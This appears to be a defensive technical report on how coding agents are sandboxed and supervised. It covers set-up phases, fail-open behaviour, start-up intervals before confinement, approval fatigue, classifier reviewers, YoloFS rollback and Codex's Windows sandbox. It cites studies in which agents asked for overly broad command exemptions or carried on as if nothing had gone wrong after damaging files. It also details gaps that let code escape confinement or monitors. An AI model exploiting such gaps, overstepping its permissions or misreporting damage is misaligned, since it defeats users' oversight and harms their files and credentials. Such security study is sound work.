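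This is inconvenient for teams that share settings through their repository, because an administrator or each developer has to add any exception the build needs separately. For unattended runs, users can leave out the project's settings when they start Claude Code. Since version 2.1.246, the sandbox's file rules have left them out too. But this removes the project's restrictions on reading and writing files as well as its exceptions, so the user's own settings have to be strict enough.

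The third approach is a whole-process sandbox in force before step 1. The harness, hooks, MCP servers and Git commands then all start inside the boundary, so nobody has to predict which project file might cause a program to run. The sandbox runtime described earlier can confine Claude Code this way. Anthropic advises users to install the runtime outside every directory the sandbox leaves writable. Otherwise, code in one session could alter the program that is supposed to confine the next.

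A launcher protects only sessions started through it, but an installer can make the launcher harder to bypass. *claude-sandbox*, a third-party wrapper for Linux development containers, replaces the ordinary `claude` command with one that first starts bubblewrap. It also installs a check that stops Claude Code if someone launches it without the wrapper. By default, the wrapper blocks internal networks but not the internet, so hostile code that runs early can still send out anything it can read.

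The protection a container gives therefore depends on what the user puts inside it. OpenAI recommends running Codex in a development container without Codex's own sandbox only for trusted repositories, because a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. For an unfamiliar project, a disposable container with no valuable credentials and a short list of permitted hosts gives better protection. The user may still have to decide first whether to trust the project, but a mistake then does much less harm.

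### Hosted agents: set-up, then work

A hosted agent runs on the provider's machines. It usually begins with an empty environment, so someone has to install the project's dependencies before the agent can build or test anything. OpenAI's Codex cloud separates this set-up phase from the agent phase:

```
1. OpenAI creates a container
2. Set-up script runs      network on; secrets available
3. OpenAI removes the secrets
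4. Agent works             network off by default; no configured secrets
```

In the set-up phase, a script can download dependencies and use secrets, such as a token for a private package registry. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, another undated page, says Codex can install dependencies automatically for projects that use common package managers such as npm and pip. Other projects can supply a set-up script. The agent phase is offline unless the user enables internet access.

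The protection depends on where a team stores its credentials. *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026) distinguishes secrets from ordinary environment variables, which last for the whole task and which the agent can read. A password stored as an ordinary variable is therefore still available in step 4.

Removing secrets before the agent starts prevents the model from leaking them by mistake or through prompt injection. It protects less against a malicious dependency, because a package's installation script runs during set-up, when the network is open and the secrets are present. Under the ordering rule, that script is untrusted input, yet it runs before the tighter limits of the agent phase apply.

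During set-up, the container still keeps the script away from the user's computer and other customers' data. The remaining risk is to whatever the team brought into the container, chiefly the source code and the registry token. Teams can reduce this risk by giving the set-up script a token that can only read packages, and by installing the exact versions in a lock file instead of the newest ones. A lock file prevents a new malicious release from entering unnoticed, though it doesn't make the listed packages safe.

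GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also has a set-up phase, which users define in a workflow file called `copilot-setup-steps.yml` in the repository, according to the April 2026 version of GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*. An older version of the documentation, from September 2025, includes an example that GitHub says downloads the project and installs its JavaScript dependencies before the agent starts.

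The file must be on the repository's default branch, according to Microsoft's February 2026 training material, *Customizing, extending, and validating the Copilot coding agent*. A proposed change to the file should therefore have no effect until someone with merge rights merges it. That reviewer needs to treat the file as code that will run with network access. By August 2026, GitHub's code-review agent also used the file by default, though a team could write a separate one. A change made for one agent can therefore affect the other.

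According to the limitations GitHub listed in July 2026, the agent's firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not to set-up steps or MCP servers. The whole agent runs on a temporary machine, but its firewall has the same gap as a local per-command sandbox.

Claude Code's cloud sessions can run a set-up script before Claude starts work, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* (July 2026). The proxy described earlier keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine, so a hostile package can't steal it during set-up or after Claude starts work. The package may be able to misuse the machine's substitute credential, but Anthropic limits that credential to a single session.

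### What the set-up phase leaves behind

The agent inherits an environment that earlier code has changed, so the end of set-up doesn't give it a clean start.

Files are the most obvious thing the set-up script leaves behind. Codex runs the script in a separate shell session, so a variable set with `export` disappears before the agent phase. OpenAI suggests keeping a variable by writing it to `~/.bashrc`, which a new shell reads when it starts. This is convenient for a harmless setting such as a program's location, but if the script writes a token there, the agent can read it after OpenAI has removed the original secret.

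A script can also leave a credential in a less visible place. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a set-up script that puts a GitHub token into Git's global configuration to download private dependencies. Git saves that configuration in a file, so the agent could find the token unless the script deletes the entry afterwards. Network limits reduce the danger, but the token could still appear in the agent's output or in the code it commits.

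Programs installed during set-up also persist, as intended, so a malicious package could replace the test runner with one that reports false results. The agent phase's limits would apply whenever the agent ran the replacement, so it couldn't simply open a forbidden connection, but it could still mislead the agent or alter the code.

A background process that starts during set-up, such as a database, may keep the access it had then if it is still running in the agent phase. Under GitHub's July 2026 rules, for example, the firewall would not apply to it. Teams can stop such processes at the end of set-up and let the agent start its own copies under the agent phase's limits.

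Caching can carry a token or altered program left by one task into the next. OpenAI says Codex stores a container's state for up to 12 hours. When Codex restores that state, it can run a maintenance script to update the project's dependencies. Vaughan explains that if the team hasn't supplied one, Codex checks out the requested branch and does no further set-up. Teams should clean up at the end of the set-up script, before the agent starts, and not rely on the environment being temporary.

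Keeping the credential out of the environment is safer still. In September 2026, OpenAI warned developers using its hosted agent service that code written by the agent can read environment variables, and advised them to keep secrets in a vault outside the sandbox. For developers who supply their own environment, OpenAI recommended a broker that adds third-party credentials to approved requests. Such an environment still needs a key to connect to OpenAI. The agent's code can read that key, but the key only permits the connection.

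### When the sandbox never starts

An agent can run unconfined for the whole session. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to the October 2026 documentation. Even if the user turns it on, it may fail to start, either because bubblewrap isn't installed on Linux or because the user is on native Windows, which the sandbox doesn't support.

If the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code fails open by default, showing a warning and running commands without sandboxing, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* from June 2026. The October version keeps that default. If the user or administrator sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true`, Claude Code fails closed by exiting at start-up.

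The table adds related cases from Anthropic's documentation of October and November 2026. Some of them fall between the two choices.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code lacks a required program, or the platform is unsupported | Commands run without the sandbox |
| The same, with `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` set to `true` | Claude Code exits at start-up |
| Claude Code lacks the optional seccomp filter on Linux | The sandbox starts but doesn't block Unix sockets |
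| A container prevents bubblewrap from setting up its process view | Sandboxed commands fail with an error |
| The separate sandbox runtime finds no settings file at its usual location | It starts with no network access and very few writable directories |
| The sandbox runtime finds an invalid settings file | It refuses to start |

A missing seccomp filter is easy to overlook because the sandbox still appears to work. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands on WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, can start programs on the Windows host through a Unix socket unless this optional filter is installed. Users who rely on the sandbox on WSL2 should therefore install it.

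If the settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, but with tighter limits than most work needs, so it neither fails open nor fails closed in the usual sense. The user soon notices that something is wrong, and nothing has escaped in the meantime. Because the runtime starts even without the file, Anthropic tells users not to take a clean start as proof that it loaded their settings.

There is a reasonable case for failing open when a developer is present. A missing package or an unsupported laptop doesn't stop their work, and a company can introduce the sandbox before every machine is ready. Some protection may also remain in Claude Code, because its automatic approval covers only commands that run inside the sandbox, and other commands go through the ordinary permission rules. That protection is lost if the user has turned off approval prompts. It also depends on the user noticing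 the warning and understanding that the session is not sandboxed.

Failing closed suits organisations that rely on the sandbox as a security control. Anthropic gives administrators a configuration that turns the sandbox on, treats its absence as an error and prevents retries outside it. This configuration would stop Claude Code from starting on a company's Windows machines, so Anthropic suggests applying it only to macOS and Linux or moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container.

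If a sandbox failure stops users from working, they may look for a way to turn the sandbox off, so it helps to limit what the failure blocks. A coding agent could refuse to run commands but still answer questions and explain which part of the sandbox is missing. Cowork has been able to do much the same since Anthropic moved its harness out of the virtual machine.

Codex sometimes can't start its Linux sandbox inside a container. OpenAI tells users in this situation to make the container provide the isolation they need, then explicitly turn off Codex's sandbox. The user therefore decides whether to run without the sandbox, and can check the container's isolation first.

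Failing open is much harder to justify in an unattended session, because nobody sees the warning and a job that ran without its sandbox can finish successfully and look like any other. Exiting with an error delays the job, but the pipeline can report the failure, and someone can install the missing program and rerun it.

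## How much does a watching user reduce the risk of an unconfined interval?

In an interactive session, the user can start the agent's first action, approve actions before they run, and notice harm afterwards. People often call all three supervision, but their timing matters because an unconfined interval may last only a few seconds.

| What the user does | When | Effect on an unconfined interval |
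|---|---|---|
| Starts the first action | Before the model requests anything | The interval may end while the user is still typing |
| Approves an action | After the model requests it, before the harness carries it out | The action waits for an answer, whether or not the sandbox is ready |
| Notices harm | After the effect | The user can stop later actions and repair some of the damage |

A program can delete a file or read a key in milliseconds, too fast for a user to notice and stop it. The user can prevent this only beforehand, by not starting the program or not approving the action. A user who notices a problem can still interrupt a long operation partway, or learn which credential to replace.

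### A model of the interval

Suppose a daemon finds and confines a coding agent shortly after it starts. Let E be the time of enrolment and A the time of the first agent action, both in seconds from launch. Let r be the number of actions per second once the agent is working. The expected number of unconfined actions, N, is then:

N = r × max(0, E − A)

If the first action comes after enrolment, E − A is negative and N is zero. The table uses assumed values to show how the result depends on the user.

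| Session | E | A | r | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended | 5 s | 2 s | 0.5 per second | 1.5 |
| Interactive, with a first prompt that delays action | 5 s | 12 s | 0.5 per second | 0 |
| The same, but with slow enrolment on a busy machine | 30 s | 12 s | 0.5 per second | 9 |

In the second row, the user prevents the unconfined actions unknowingly, and only because typing causes a delay. The third row shows that this protection disappears if enrolment takes longer than typing.

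N includes harmless actions as well as harmful ones. If one action in a thousand were harmful by accident, an unattended session with N = 1.5 would produce 0.0015 harmful unconfined actions on average. A developer who ran a few such sessions a week would probably never see a harmful one, but a company that ran 10,000 sessions should expect about 15.

That calculation doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker who controls a file the agent reads early can try to make the first action harmful. It also counts every action equally, though one might be a short command that lists a directory and another might be a build that starts hundreds of processes, some of which could stay unconfined after the daemon has moved their parent.

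### When the first prompt does not delay the first action

The model assumes that nothing risky happens before A. Start-up code breaks this assumption because a project's hooks and MCP servers can run before the user types anything, and typing slowly gives this code more time to run.

The ordering rule allows for this by using U, the time of the first untrusted input, as well as A. The length of the exposure, T, is:

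T = max(0, E − min(U, A))

If a hook from an unfamiliar project runs after 1 second and enrolment takes 5 seconds, the exposure lasts 4 seconds, even if the user sends the first prompt after 12 seconds. The rate of 0.5 actions per second, which was plausible for a model that has to produce each request, also no longer applies. The hook is an ordinary program that can carry out thousands of file operations in those 4 seconds.

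A resumed session can also break the assumption. When a user reopens an earlier conversation, the harness normally sends the old messages back to the model. If one of them contains hostile text from a web page, the untrusted input arrived before the new process started. The user may also need to type only "continue". If that takes 3 seconds and the other values stay the same, the agent carries out one unconfined action on average. A harness that resumed unfinished work automatically wouldn't wait for the user.

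The first prompt also delays only the session's first action. Suppose an MCP server crashes after an hour and another service restarts it outside the confined group of processes. The restarted server has its own unconfined interval, and the agent may send it a request immediately.

### Whether to tolerate a short interval

Late enrolment can cover an agent that the user started without the proper launcher, which is a large improvement if the alternative is no sandbox. At the assumed rate, an agent carries out 1,800 actions in an hour, so 1.5 unconfined actions are less than 0.1% of the total. If mistakes are spread evenly over the session, the sandbox would cover nearly all of the risk.

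In interactive use, the remaining exposure may be even smaller. A vendor's harness that reads nothing from the project before enrolment is much like a browser process that loads its libraries before it receives a web page. If the user then takes several seconds to write a prompt, a short unconfined interval may end before the agent takes any action.

The first argument against tolerating the interval is that nothing forces enrolment to finish before the user submits a prompt. Enrolment may normally take less time than typing, but a busy machine, a slow daemon or a pasted prompt can reverse the order, and the user gets no sign of it. The same setup may also run unattended later, if someone schedules a task that used to be started by hand.

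Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, objected to such gaps in a 2026 social media post. He worried more about how quickly a coding agent acting as an adversary could react to its environment than about its intelligence. "Races cannot exist", he wrote. A race is a fault whose result depends on which of two events happens first, such as enrolment and a file access. Human attackers may struggle to use a gap of a fraction of a second, but software can check for it continuously.

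Sakkinen offered no measurements, and his remark concerns hostile agents, so it doesn't show that ordinary accidents are likely in a short interval. He does expect a careless user to suffer damage eventually, so he recommends a detailed sandbox to protect files in the home directory, inside a container with a disposable file system. His tool, Landstrip, provides the detailed sandbox, using Landlock for files and a small supervising program for some network calls. Version 0.3.0 could not allow or deny particular domains.

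The strongest reason to remove the interval is that users lose little by doing so. The harness can block all actions until it has confirmed that the sandbox is in force. In the interactive example, enrolment finishes after 5 seconds and the user's prompt arrives after 12, so this check would cause no delay. In the unattended example, it would delay the first action by 3 seconds. A launcher that confines the agent from its first instruction also removes the interval, and it covers start-up code too.

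### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt can stop an action no matter how fast it would run, because the harness waits for the user's answer. But this helps only if the user is paying attention and can recognise a harmful request.

Claude Code originally allowed reads and asked users for approval before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with users paying less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts.

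Sandboxing let Claude Code run commands without asking if the sandbox limited what they could do. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own internal use.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show that the sandbox prevented 84% of accidents or that users examined the remaining prompts more carefully. It also comes from employees of the company that built the tool, and their projects and settings may differ from those of other users. Sandboxing may help users be more attentive by leaving them fewer decisions, but some of the prompts it removes would have given them a chance to protect files inside the workspace.

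### Why an approval rate is not a detection rate

The approval rate is the share of all requests that users allow, while the detection rate is the share of harmful requests that they refuse. Calculating the detection rate requires knowing which requests were harmful, and Anthropic's 93% figure doesn't include that information.

Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful, and approve 930. The 70 refusals might include all 10 harmful prompts or none, so the same 93% approval rate is consistent with a detection rate of 100% or zero. A careful user would also approve most prompts if most were harmless, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

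An experiment can measure detection by including requests that participants should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

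The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. By these figures, they approved about 73% of all requests. If only one request in 100 had been unnecessary, then at the same rates they would have approved about 94% of all requests, close to Anthropic's figure, while still refusing nearly 60% of the unnecessary ones.

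This comparison doesn't establish how well developers detect harm. Yan's participants were not developers, the assistant had no access to real accounts, and some of the unnecessary actions were mild. One was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. In real use, harmful requests may be much rarer, and people may become less alert when they almost never see one.

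A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. After statistical adjustment, their refusal rate for unnecessary actions was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that was asked to approve each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the task. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead.

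### What developers report about their own attention

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could select more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

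About three-quarters of the survey respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges more carefully than other requests. In a controlled environment, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission, and three interviewees said they paid less attention. Relaxing scrutiny is reasonable if the environment is in fact controlled, but risky if the sandbox has failed to start or has not yet taken effect.

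*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The proportion was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace checking the command, because a command that sends a password elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

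Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues found this association even after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. People who delegate more may hear about more incidents, so the association doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

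Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample of developers. They show that inattentive approval is common enough to plan for, but they can't provide a detection rate either.

### Automatic reviewers

A model can review requests instead of the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Like a user, it can refuse an action before it happens, but without the fatigue that repeated prompts cause. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan since version 2.1.283. A user watching such a session may therefore never see many requests that an older version would have shown.

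*Ajar* (2026), a paper on how much privilege agent defences leave open, says auto mode's classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's declared environment. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. Unlike the 93% approval figure, the 83% is a detection rate.

The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from a small test, however. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the test set contained 52 selected actions, so the classifier missed about nine. Even if the 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Because the actions were selected, the rate in ordinary use could also lie outside that range.

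Auto mode also treats instructions from the user differently. In the tests for *Ajar*, it allowed every call that the user's message contained an instruction to make. The researchers therefore put the instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model, to measure what the classifier would refuse. Anthropic's phishing exercise relied on a similar weakness.

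Codex has a similar option. According to OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, approval requests go to the user by default, but a setting can send eligible ones to a reviewing agent. The reviewer doesn't change the sandbox's limits or examine actions that the sandbox already allows.

OpenAI uses this option for its own developers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the reviewing agent receives the planned action and recent context. The agent can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has sufficiently authorised it. OpenAI does not report the agent's detection rate there.

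A reviewer can also pass difficult requests to the user, in which case the result depends on both. Yan's experiment tested this arrangement with another group, made up of 44 participants. A model handled eight of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven unnecessary ones, which should have been refused. The participants blocked only 53.9% of the unnecessary actions.

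Start-up code bypasses automatic reviewers just as it bypasses approval prompts.

### Approved exceptions

A user's approval can also create an unconfined interval. If the user allows a command to run outside the sandbox, that command is never enrolled, even if the sandbox was ready when the session began. The interval lasts until the command and anything it starts have finished.

When a command fails inside its sandbox, Codex can ask the user for permission to run it outside. One test in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) required agents to run ordinary-looking build and maintenance commands that also damaged the project. Codex asked to run the commands outside its sandbox, but Zhong and colleagues didn't count this as a success because the prompt gave the user no sign of the hidden damage.

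A lasting approval is harder still to judge. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex wrote a longer command that checked for the file, made the change with the text editor `sed` and searched for the result. It then offered to stop asking about any command beginning with `sed -i`. Accepting would have allowed it to edit any file the user could edit. A rule for the exact command would have been safer, but would probably never have matched a later command.

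OpenAI also lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval. Its examples are commands that read information about code changes or the state of servers. It can block more dangerous commands or require approval for them. These narrow exceptions spare users many prompts, but they carry the same risk as Claude Code's exemptions if a permitted command depends on files the agent can change.

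Repeated requests for exceptions can also make a sandbox less protective. Zhong and colleagues found 41 public reports in which a sandbox had blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files inside it, and concluded that repeated prompts push users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox that allows the files and hosts a project needs will produce fewer requests, so users will have fewer occasions to approve one carelessly.

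### Noticing harm after it happens

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent work and step in when necessary. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, but they also approved actions automatically about twice as often.

Interrupting an agent works best for problems that develop slowly. A user can often stop an unsuitable redesign before it has gone far, but has little chance of stopping a deletion that takes a few milliseconds. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents had interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, the most common reason. Only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

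Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed the problem, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed.

Noticing the problem immediately often didn't help. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases involved permanent loss of at least some data, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The agent's account was also unreliable, since in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

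These percentages don't apply to all coding-agent sessions. People are more likely to report harm they notice, so the share that goes unnoticed could be much higher than 8%. Zhong and colleagues say the unnoticed cases came from security researchers and typically involved secretly stolen credentials.

Logs can reveal harm that nobody saw on the screen. OpenAI records users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls and the network proxy's decisions, and uses these records to investigate security alerts. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Even a complete log can only help someone learn that a password was stolen and replace it after the theft.

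### Undoing changes with YoloFS

If a user can easily reverse a change, it matters less that they notice it late. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, makes changes to files reversible and asks about sensitive reads before they happen. It works as follows:

1. The harness runs each of the agent's commands through YoloFS, which sits between the command and the computer's ordinary file system.
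2. When the command changes a file, YoloFS stages the change, which means that it stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. Later commands see the new version.
3. If the command tries to open a path that requires permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. It denies access if nobody answers in time.
4. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
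5. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit changes or approve its own requests.

The prompts in step 3 name a file, which is usually easier to judge than a command. For example, when a malicious dependency tries to open the user's private key during a build, YoloFS can prompt the user to decide whether the build may read it. A prompt to approve the build command beforehand would not have mentioned the key.

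Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS's undo mechanism on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. One command, for example, was supposed to format code but also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored an earlier snapshot in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the task, but the changes were staged, so a user could have rejected them.

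The original files survived in all 11 tasks, partly because the design lets nothing reach them until the user commits. For the last three tasks, the outcome would depend on whether the user spotted the problem during the review, and no real users took part. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and harmful changes would be harder to find among legitimate ones in a large project.

A separate test measured how often prompts interrupt the user during 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. An automated driver answered the prompts and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could.

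| Configuration | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interactions, but Codex needed no more interactions than YoloFS and completed slightly more tasks. YoloFS's advantage over Codex is therefore in what the user can see and undo, not in the number of prompts. The results apply to versions from early 2026, such as Claude Code 2.1.45. Because the driver always agreed, the results don't show whether people would make better decisions.

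In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched the speed of the ordinary file system except when committing more than 100,000 files, which took 3.5 seconds longer. It keeps past versions in a separate record, so taking more snapshots doesn't slow down normal work.

YoloFS doesn't remove the need for early enrolment, because staging can reverse only changes made after it begins. In the design described above, staging covers the commands the agent runs. If a project's hook changed a file before the first of those commands, the change would go straight to the real file, and discarding the session would not restore it.

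Some effects also can't be undone by restoring a file system snapshot. A snapshot can't take back a leaked key, recall a sent message, or restore records that a command deleted from a remote database. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied. To prevent these effects, the restriction or refusal has to come before the action.

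## What do deployed coding tools confine, and from what moment?

Claude Code, Codex and the code editors Cursor and Zed have built-in sandboxes, which mainly cover the commands an agent runs. Docker Sandboxes and NVIDIA OpenShell are separate products that can enclose an entire agent from another vendor. The table below describes local use with default settings and dates each source, because these products change quickly.

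The sources differ in date and in how close they are to the product. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* dates from November 2026, but the account of Cursor's default behaviour comes from *Terminal*, a Cursor documentation page from May 2026. Zed described its sandbox in August 2026. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) is an article by a Docker Captain, a member of the company's programme for outside experts, and not the product manual. OpenShell is at an early stage, and NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* covers a preview version from March 2026. Red Hat, which sells a platform that can run OpenShell, published its own description and tests in July.

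| Tool and source | Mechanism | Default file access | Default network access | On by default? | What it encloses | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command sandbox (Anthropic, October 2026) | macOS: Seatbelt. Linux and WSL2: bubblewrap. Native Windows: none | Reads almost everywhere; writes to the working directory and a temporary directory | No hosts until the user or a classifier approves them | No | Shell commands and their child processes | At the start of each command |
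| Claude Code in the sandbox runtime (Anthropic, November 2026) | macOS: Seatbelt. Linux and WSL2: bubblewrap | Writes only to a few built-in directories until the user adds more | None until the user adds hosts | No; the user starts Claude Code through it | The harness and everything it starts | Before Claude Code starts |
| Codex (OpenAI, May 2026; OpenAI, July 2026) | macOS: Seatbelt. Linux and WSL2: bubblewrap and seccomp. Native Windows: separate accounts, file permissions and firewall rules | Reads almost everywhere; writes to the workspace and temporary directories | Off | Yes | Built-in file operations, commands and their child processes | At the start of each command |
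| Cursor (Cursor, May 2026; Cursor, November 2026) | macOS: Seatbelt. Linux: Landlock and seccomp, or bubblewrap as a fallback. Windows: the Linux sandbox in WSL2 | Reads across the disk; writes to the workspace and temporary directories | Blocked | Yes | Terminal commands and their child processes | At the start of each command |
| Zed (Zed, August 2026) | macOS: Seatbelt. Linux: bubblewrap. Windows: WSL only | Writes to the project, except `.git` | None | Yes | The agent's terminal and web-fetching tools | When the agent uses either tool |
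| Docker Sandboxes (Docker, May 2026) | A small virtual machine on macOS, Windows and Linux | The workspace and the virtual machine's own disk | Depends on a policy that the user picks at first sign-in | No; the user starts the agent through it | The whole agent and its own Docker service | Before the agent starts |
| NVIDIA OpenShell (NVIDIA, March 2026; Red Hat, July 2026) | Linux: Landlock, an unprivileged account and a filtering proxy | Reads system directories; writes to the sandbox's own directory and `/tmp` | Only hosts that the policy lists | No; someone has to deploy it | The whole agent | When the agent process starts inside it |

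Of the sandboxes in the table, the sandbox runtime and Docker Sandboxes clearly cover the agent's start-up code. Red Hat describes OpenShell as a wrapper around the agent process but doesn't give the order of its start-up steps.

### Codex: sandboxed commands with the network off

According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, when a developer starts Codex in a version-controlled project with the recommended settings, it can read files, edit the workspace and run commands there without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to run a command that uses the network.

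If a test in the project tries to add a line to the developer's shell startup file, the write fails because the file is outside the workspace. If the test tries to read a private key, it succeeds because Codex can read files almost anywhere by default, as the OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. But the test can't send the key to a server because it has no network connection. Blocking the network therefore provides much of the protection for secrets, and a user who allows network access should also tighten the read rules.

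One setting gives commands a network connection, and a separate one filters their traffic. In the May 2026 version, the filtering proxy was off by default, so a user who turned on only the connection gave commands unrestricted outbound access. With both settings on, commands could not reach any outside host until the user allowed it, and a rule that denied a host overrode any rule that allowed it.

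OpenAI describes the proxy's protection against DNS rebinding as best-effort, because the proxy doesn't tie the connection to the address it checked. OpenAI advises users who face that threat to add lower-level network controls.

Codex can still search the web when the network is turned off for commands, because search is a separate tool. By default, the tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the agent with a newly planted page, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. When a user gives Codex full access, live search becomes the default.

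Codex's sandbox covers its built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts, according to OpenAI's June 2026 overview. MCP servers, connections to other applications, and tools that operate a browser or the desktop have their own controls. For example, Codex always requires approval for a call that an MCP tool labels as destructive, but a tool that omits the label can avoid this check.

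According to OpenAI's July 2026 documentation, Codex refuses to run a command if macOS can't enforce the user's chosen policy. It also refuses policies that the Linux or Windows sandbox doesn't support.

Codex's permission profiles, a beta feature in July 2026, let users write detailed rules for files and hosts. But if any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the profile. Someone who copies a strict profile into an old configuration may therefore still have the old, looser limits and not notice.

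### How Codex confines a command on Windows

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when Wiesen joined the team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions.

The Codex team found problems with all three of the existing Windows features it considered. AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run any developer tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can't work directly on the user's project and isn't available in the Home edition of Windows. Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. Using them would have meant marking the whole workspace as less trusted, which would have let every other less trusted process on the computer change its files.

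The team's first prototype used write-restricted tokens. A token is the record of identity and privileges that Windows attaches to a process. A process with a write-restricted token can write only where both the user and an extra identity in the token have permission. Codex created an identity for its sandbox alone and gave that identity write access to the workspace, except for protected directories such as `.git`.

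The prototype limited file writes well but could not reliably block network access. It pointed the proxy variables at a non-working address and placed a dummy version of `ssh` ahead of the real one in the search path. Ordinary tools failed to connect, but a program that ignored the variables and opened its own connection could still reach the internet.

Windows Firewall can block such a program, but the team couldn't write a firewall rule for sandboxed commands alone while those commands ran under the developer's own account. The current design therefore uses separate accounts:

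1. During set-up, a program with administrator rights creates two local accounts. It also adds firewall rules that block all outbound traffic from one of them.
2. When the model requests a command, the harness starts a small runner program under one of these accounts.
3. The runner creates a write-restricted token for that account.
4. The runner starts the command with the token.

The runner starts without the restricted token, but it only prepares the token and launches the command. The command has both file and network limits from its first instruction. A Linux launcher achieves the same result when it forks, restricts the child and then executes the target.

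The new accounts can't automatically read everything the developer can, so the set-up program also grants them read access to common directories. It does this in the background because it can be slow, so a command that runs before the access is granted may fail to read a file it needs. This delay is safer than a delay in applying restrictions, because the command temporarily has too little access rather than too much.

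Codex also keeps a version of the earlier design, called `unelevated`, as a fallback. OpenAI prefers the design with separate accounts in its May 2026 Windows guide, and describes the fallback's network isolation as weaker in its July documentation.

### Claude Code: a choice of boundaries

Claude Code's command sandbox is optional. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, users can turn it on for one project with the `/sandbox` command or for all projects in their own settings.

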